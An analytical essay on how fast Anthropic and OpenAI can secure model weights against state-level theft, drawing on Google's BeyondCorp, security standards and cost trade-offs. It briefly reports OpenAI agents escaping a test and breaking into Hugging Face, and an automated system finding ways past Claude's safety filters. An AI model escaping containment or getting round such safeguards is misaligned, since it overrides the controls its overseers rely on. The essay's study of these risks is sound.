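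An optimist can argue that this is enough:

1. Google was slow because it had to invent its methods and move old systems onto them.
2. Other developers can now read about those methods or buy them.
3. Anthropic and OpenAI have more money than Google had in 2010, and fewer people and systems to convert.
4. They can therefore catch up with Google in a few years.

The argument is about catching up with Google. Stopping attacks by a leading state is harder, and Google hasn't shown that it can do that.

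### What took Google so long

Google had to invent a lot because it had no published design to copy for BeyondCorp when it decided in 2011 that its old network was a problem.

But Google's papers on the migration also describe more routine problems, such as muddled equipment records, forgotten services and a growing list of exceptions. A company that buys a finished access system today still has to find out which devices it owns and which of its tools will break under the new rules.

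Some of this work is slow no matter how many people do it. Google often logged what its programs and staff were doing before it started blocking anything. A program that runs once a quarter may not show up in a month of logs. If a company starts blocking too early, it breaks something important, and staff start asking for exceptions.

Hardware keys are a useful example because the technology was comparatively simple. Most of Google's staff switched to them in about 18 months, but the last holdouts seem to have taken roughly another 18 months.

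Google hasn't published a breakdown of how it spent the eight years. A newcomer can probably skip most of the invention and much of the migration, but not the work of finding and closing exceptions.

### What a newcomer can't read or buy

The second premise is true of hardware keys, access checks and signed software builds, but not of the controls for fast-changing machine-learning code and AI agents, which are among the most important for protecting weights. Anthropic and OpenAI have to invent these controls themselves, so part of the reason Google was slow applies to them too.

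Papers are also a poor way to learn judgement. Security staff need it to decide which of a thousand alerts to follow up, or to refuse a senior researcher an exception. In the Ding case, Google had the logs and the staff to read them, but the investigator still closed the case too early.

Hiring people who have done this before is probably the quickest way for a company to acquire the skills that Google's papers leave out. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, said that in 2022 the team was him and one colleague, both part-time. By February 2024 it had a few dozen people under Jason Clinton, who had long experience at Google, and Anthropic planned to double it soon.

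CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reported in August 2026 that Anthropic had redirected about 150 product engineers to security. That is almost 3% of its workforce. These engineers know Anthropic's own systems, which helps a lot with hardening them, but presumably few have experience defending a company against foreign intelligence services. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* describes the move as a secondment. If the engineers later return to their products, someone else will have to maintain what they built.

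### More money, fewer people and very fast growth

Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and another $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi, who went through its prospectus. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that the company's stock market debut in November raised a further $81 billion. Much of this money will go on computing power, for which thezvi puts the company's commitments at roughly $800 billion. Even so, a shortage of cash is unlikely to hold back its ordinary security work.

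Anthropic is also fairly small. It had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, roughly a tenth of the number of Google employees who had hardware keys a decade earlier.

But Anthropic won't stay small, and it has already changed since it wrote its 2023 policy. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 45% higher than in the quarter before, which thezvi calls disappointing. Growth like that brings new staff, suppliers and data centres, and each can give attackers new ways in. In October 2026, Anthropic added the physical security of data centres, and the security of the computing platforms it runs there, to its goals because it was building more sites and running more of its software directly on the machines.

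Google also grew quickly while rebuilding its security, so growth doesn't make the task impossible. But a growing developer can complete everything on its original list and still be behind.

### Anthropic's twenty months to ASL-3

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally required stronger protections for more dangerous models. The baseline, ASL-2, was meant to stop opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 applied once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. The company expected to need ASL-4 for still more capable models, and wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) that the ASL-4 security standard would protect weights from states.

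In October 2024, about a year after the first version, Anthropic published the controls it planned for ASL-3 and said many were already in place. The controls included research tools that don't give direct access to weights, sweeps of its offices for listening devices, and fake weight files to expose intruders. By the end of March 2025 it had also set up an executive risk council and built an in-house security team, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*.

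Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had not established that the model needed this level of protection but could no longer rule it out. It also wanted to practise with the controls before they became necessary.

The new standard added more than 100 controls to those the company already had for ASL-2. They cover employees' devices, suppliers, offices and cloud services, as well as attempts to widen limited access or move data out. Some work together. For example, the two-party rule for access to weights also requires a hardware key and a stated reason, and the permission expires automatically.

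Anthropic reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or "security-adjacent" roles, just above the low end of the 5% to 10% that it had expected to need under its own standard.

Anthropic took 20 months to get from its first policy in 2023 to ASL-3 in May 2025. This is the best evidence for the optimists, because in that time the company put in place versions of most of the controls that Google has published for staff and software. But Anthropic didn't start from nothing, and when it reached ASL-3 it still had exceptions to remove and only preliminary limits on outgoing data. Outside auditors had also found significant room for improvement in an early design, though Anthropic didn't publish the details.

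### Who can still steal weights under ASL-3

Anthropic is open about the attackers that ASL-3 does not cover:

| Attacker | Does ASL-3 cover it? |
|---|---|
| Activist hackers, criminal groups and terrorist organisations | Yes |
| Corporate espionage teams | Yes |
| State hackers using broad, untargeted methods | Yes |
| State hackers who specifically target Anthropic | No |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the ability to build new attacks from zero-days | No |
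| Insiders with no access to systems that process weights | Yes |
| Insiders who have that access or can request it | No |
| Insiders working for a state or under its pressure | No |

Anthropic justified leaving the strongest outside attackers out of its ASL-3 security standard by saying that its model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This makes sense for the danger ASL-3 addressed, which was that a model could help someone with undergraduate training make weapons. A state with its own weapons laboratories has little use for that help.

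It makes less sense for a state that wants to speed up its own AI research or break into foreign networks. Such a state would gain a lot from stolen weights, whatever it already knows about biology. The standard therefore leaves out the attacker most likely to attempt a serious theft.

Until the May 2025 change that Anthropic cited in its reply to Habryka, the only insiders the policy explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic widened the exclusion in the same month that it activated the standard, and called the change a minor revision. The change is not minor for judging how quickly a company can build good security, because protecting weights from a dishonest engineer with valid access is among the hardest parts of the job. Anthropic met its deadline without claiming to have done this, though it said it would keep working on sophisticated insiders.

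The similar names are misleading here. RAND's SL3 includes protection against insiders, so a company can meet ASL-3 without reaching SL3.

### Goals instead of commitments

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had removed a requirement to pause training if its models became more capable than it could safely control, and would instead publish goals and openly grade its progress. Anthropic argued that the world might be less safe if careful developers stopped while others carried on.

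Security was part of the reason for the change. According to the summary *responsible scaling policy v3*, Anthropic thought it might be impossible to meet the higher levels alone, and cited RAND's view that robust protection against states was "currently not possible" and would need help from the national security community. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this, but its old policy at least made the lack of such protection a reason to stop.

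The new roadmap's main security goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. The public can't see the list, because publishing it could help attackers. A second goal, due on 1 January 2027, is to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models.

These dates are uncomfortably late. Under the 2025 policy, a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress would have required at least ASL-4 security, enough to stop states. Anthropic now thinks a model like that could arrive in early 2027, months before the deadline for its broad security-hardening programme. Anthropic may finish the work early, and the models may arrive later than it fears. But a few years will be enough only if the security is ready before the models are worth a state's best effort.

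Anthropic also planned more ambitious research. Its *Previous goals* listed candidates including using confidential computing throughout a model's development and a trial in which staff would work with models only through an interface, never with the raw weights. The company chose two other projects, a small mock-up of a highly secure research environment and a way to verify which weights produced an answer. In May 2026 it delayed the mock-up's first phase by four and a half months so that people could work on ordinary hardening. That was probably the right choice, but Anthropic had to make it despite having more than $100 billion in the bank, which suggests that skilled people are scarcer than money.

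In late 2026 the company put more of its resources into security. Besides moving the 150 engineers, it said in August that it was blocking outgoing traffic by default on its computing clusters and letting fewer accounts reach weights, ITPro reported. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January, partly to protect the weights better. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to security, alignment and related work. It had built highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and was replacing some outside software with its own.

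This was three years after the first policy. Anthropic still needed to delay a model for this work, which suggests that 20 months had not been enough to finish it.

### OpenAI's later start

OpenAI's record is harder to reconstruct because the company has published less, and much of the available information comes from people who were unhappy there. Five people told Reuters that staff had raised concerns about security before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, as NDTV reported. They took these concerns to senior leaders and the board. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

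The first known intrusion followed in early 2023, and Aschenbrenner wrote his memo the same year. OpenAI's current security chief, Dane Stuckey, joined in October 2024, almost two years after ChatGPT's launch. In July 2025, it became public that the company had tightened its rules on who could discuss which project, enter which room or connect a system to the internet. The following summer, its own agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face.

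The biggest known security effort began only in August 2026, when Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development at OpenAI, reportedly moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security. The sprint shows how fast a rich company can work through a list of known problems when it decides to.

In November, OpenAI announced its next sprint, with Cathedral, after Reuters had asked for comment on the staff warnings. OpenAI may well have planned the sprint earlier, so the timing doesn't prove that it was a response to the article. Either way, inviting a firm that has just broken into a competitor is a good idea.

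Sprints work well for fixing flaws, but Google's experience suggests that much of the work is maintenance. OpenAI says it now regularly reviews its internal tools. Those reviews will matter more than any sprint if they continue after the attention fades.

OpenAI disputes that it ignored its staff. A spokesperson, Elana Widmann, told Reuters that the company was one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invested heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and states. She said its recent actions showed the security programme "identifying risks and responding decisively". That fairly describes how OpenAI found the recording device in its conference room, but it fits the July break-in by Hacktron less well, because the intruders told OpenAI about the problem.

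### AI on both sides

Google did most of its rebuild without AI that could find vulnerabilities in code. Anthropic and OpenAI have such models, which may be the best reason to expect them to rebuild faster.

Amodei said that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that the number was typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry. He didn't say how many were serious or how many could have given an attacker access to the weights. The figure shows that AI can find flaws in bulk, and that Anthropic's systems still had many of them more than a year after the company activated ASL-3.

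Anthropic made a more careful comparison of AI with people in a related area. It built an automated system to find ways past the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons, and compared it with the outside experts it pays for such discoveries. Across eight questions and three generations of filters, the system won 23 of 24 contests and tied the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the experts had had weeks to months. Tricking a filter is different from breaking into a server, but both involve a long search for a weakness, and AI seems to shorten that search greatly.

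Attackers get the same help. OpenAI described publicly downloadable models with hacking abilities as only a few months behind the best models, according to Help Net Security. Anyone can run such a model without its developer watching. So if a defender's best model can find a flaw today, an attacker's model may be able to find it within months. The 2026 break-ins by Hacktron and Cathedral suggest that the gap can be even shorter.

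The defender has a real advantage, since it can search its own code before anyone else sees it. But AI also helps its engineers produce more code to search. Suppose a company adds *g* new flaws a month and finds and fixes a fraction *f* of those outstanding. The backlog settles at

*g* / *f*.

If 1,000 new flaws appear each month and half of the outstanding ones are fixed each month, the backlog settles at 2,000. If AI raises *f*, the share fixed each month, from 50% to 100%, the backlog falls to 1,000. If AI also doubles the number of new flaws, the backlog returns to 2,000. These numbers are invented, but an increase in new flaws is a real possibility. WPXI reported that METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI was much of the reason.

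AI does little to speed up other parts of the job. It can't build a fence around a data centre or make a supplier renegotiate a contract. OpenAI itself advises companies to start with scans that change nothing, add automated responses gradually and leave high-impact decisions to people. This is sensible, because an AI system that can change security settings is another insider risk. It also means that companies will fix weaknesses more slowly than they find them.

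### How long SL4 and SL5 would take

Even a developer that caught up with Google would still have to reach the levels meant for states. The public estimates for SL5 are rough and measure different things:

| Source | Estimate | Latest date implied |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, as Ladish described it in February 2024 | As long as five years for some of the research and development | Early 2029 |
| SL5 Task Force, May 2025 | The option to deploy SL5 within three years, ideally less | May 2028 |
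| Thiergart's own view of when it needs to happen, May 2025 | One to two years | May 2027 |

The estimates are closer than they look. Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, gave one to two years as the time in which she thinks the threat requires SL5 to be available to developers, not as a prediction. Adopting it would take longer. The first of those years has passed, and the group is still researching and prototyping, according to multipliercg's *Securing AI from exfiltration*.

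Estimates for SL4 are vaguer. Thiergart thinks developers can reach it without the industry-wide and government cooperation that SL5 requires. If so, a rich company that started in 2023 could plausibly reach SL4 within a few years, though no company has publicly shown that it has.

Ladish thinks SL5 requires a great deal of difficult engineering but no new fundamental science. Even this seems slightly optimistic, because Thiergart's list of open questions includes what AI insiders will be able to do and whether a model protected at SL5 can still answer customers at all. If it can't, a company would have to choose between the highest level of security and most of its income.

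Both think the government has to help. It knows more about foreign intelligence services than any company, and Thiergart suggests that American intelligence staff could test developers' defences. But the government's usual methods suit AI companies badly. Security clearances take too long, and many essential engineers are not American citizens. She thinks extreme compartmentalisation would reduce productivity too much, and few researchers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. Someone would have to design faster vetting before the government's experience could help AI companies much.

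Government help doesn't guarantee security either. Ladish points to the F-35 fighter. The United States spent more than $50 billion on its intellectual property alone, but Chinese hackers still stole many of the plans by first breaking into less secure contractors. AI developers also have many contractors.

### Why a company may still choose speed

Suppose a developer could reach SL5 in a few years by spending enough. Ladish guesses this would take about a third of its total budget, though he admits the figure isn't well calibrated. A company that spent this much while its competitors didn't would fall behind. Ladish thinks companies have enough reason of their own to reach SL3, and in some cases SL4, but not SL5.

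Anthropic's six-week delay gives an idea of the trade-off. Amodei called it "very substantial in a race" where American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of the main Chinese developers, as quoted in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. Suppose that the lead is 12 months, that a theft would wipe it out, and that the extra work halves the chance of a theft from 20% to 10%. Six weeks is about 1.4 months, so the expected lead is

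0.8 × 12 = 9.6 months without the delay, and

0.9 × (12 − 1.4) ≈ 9.5 months with it.

The company ends up very slightly worse off, even though it has halved the risk. If its lead is only six months, the delay hurts it more, leaving about 4.1 months instead of 4.8. The calculation is crude, since better security would also protect later models, and it leaves out everyone else who would suffer if a hostile state or a terrorist group got the weights. A company that cares only about its lead will therefore do too little to protect them, and will do even less when its competitors are closer.

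Former employees say AI companies behave this way. DePue complained that AI leaders put speed first, even over security against America's greatest adversaries. Widmann's reply about heavy investment doesn't really address this complaint, because a company can spend a lot on security and still refuse every measure that slows its researchers.

Amodei answers that Anthropic has made such sacrifices, at many points giving up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Thezvi agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts its own interests, but says that at other times it doesn't.

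Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is more dismissive of the latest example. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for training the new model or will see when training starts. The company's October prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. Tech Trenches accepts that something probably was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus has legal consequences, but points out that Anthropic's products kept coming out on schedule. However, a delay is least disruptive before training, since there are no weights to steal yet, and the company may have lost something by it even if customers didn't notice.

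Governments could change the incentives. Thiergart suggests giving companies cheaper power or exemptions from building rules once they reach a certain security level. AI developers badly want both, and both would partly make up for the time they spend on security. Amodei wants the law to block the training or release of models above certain capability levels unless safety and security have improved to match. Such a rule would also bind competitors, so a careful company would lose less by obeying it.

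Any such law needs someone who can check the security from inside. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let independent evaluators work in the company with access like an employee's. According to thezvi, the companies have let evaluators in but have not shown them everything an employee can see, partly to protect their intellectual property. Broad access also conflicts with security, because each evaluator who has it is one more insider the companies would have to protect the weights from.
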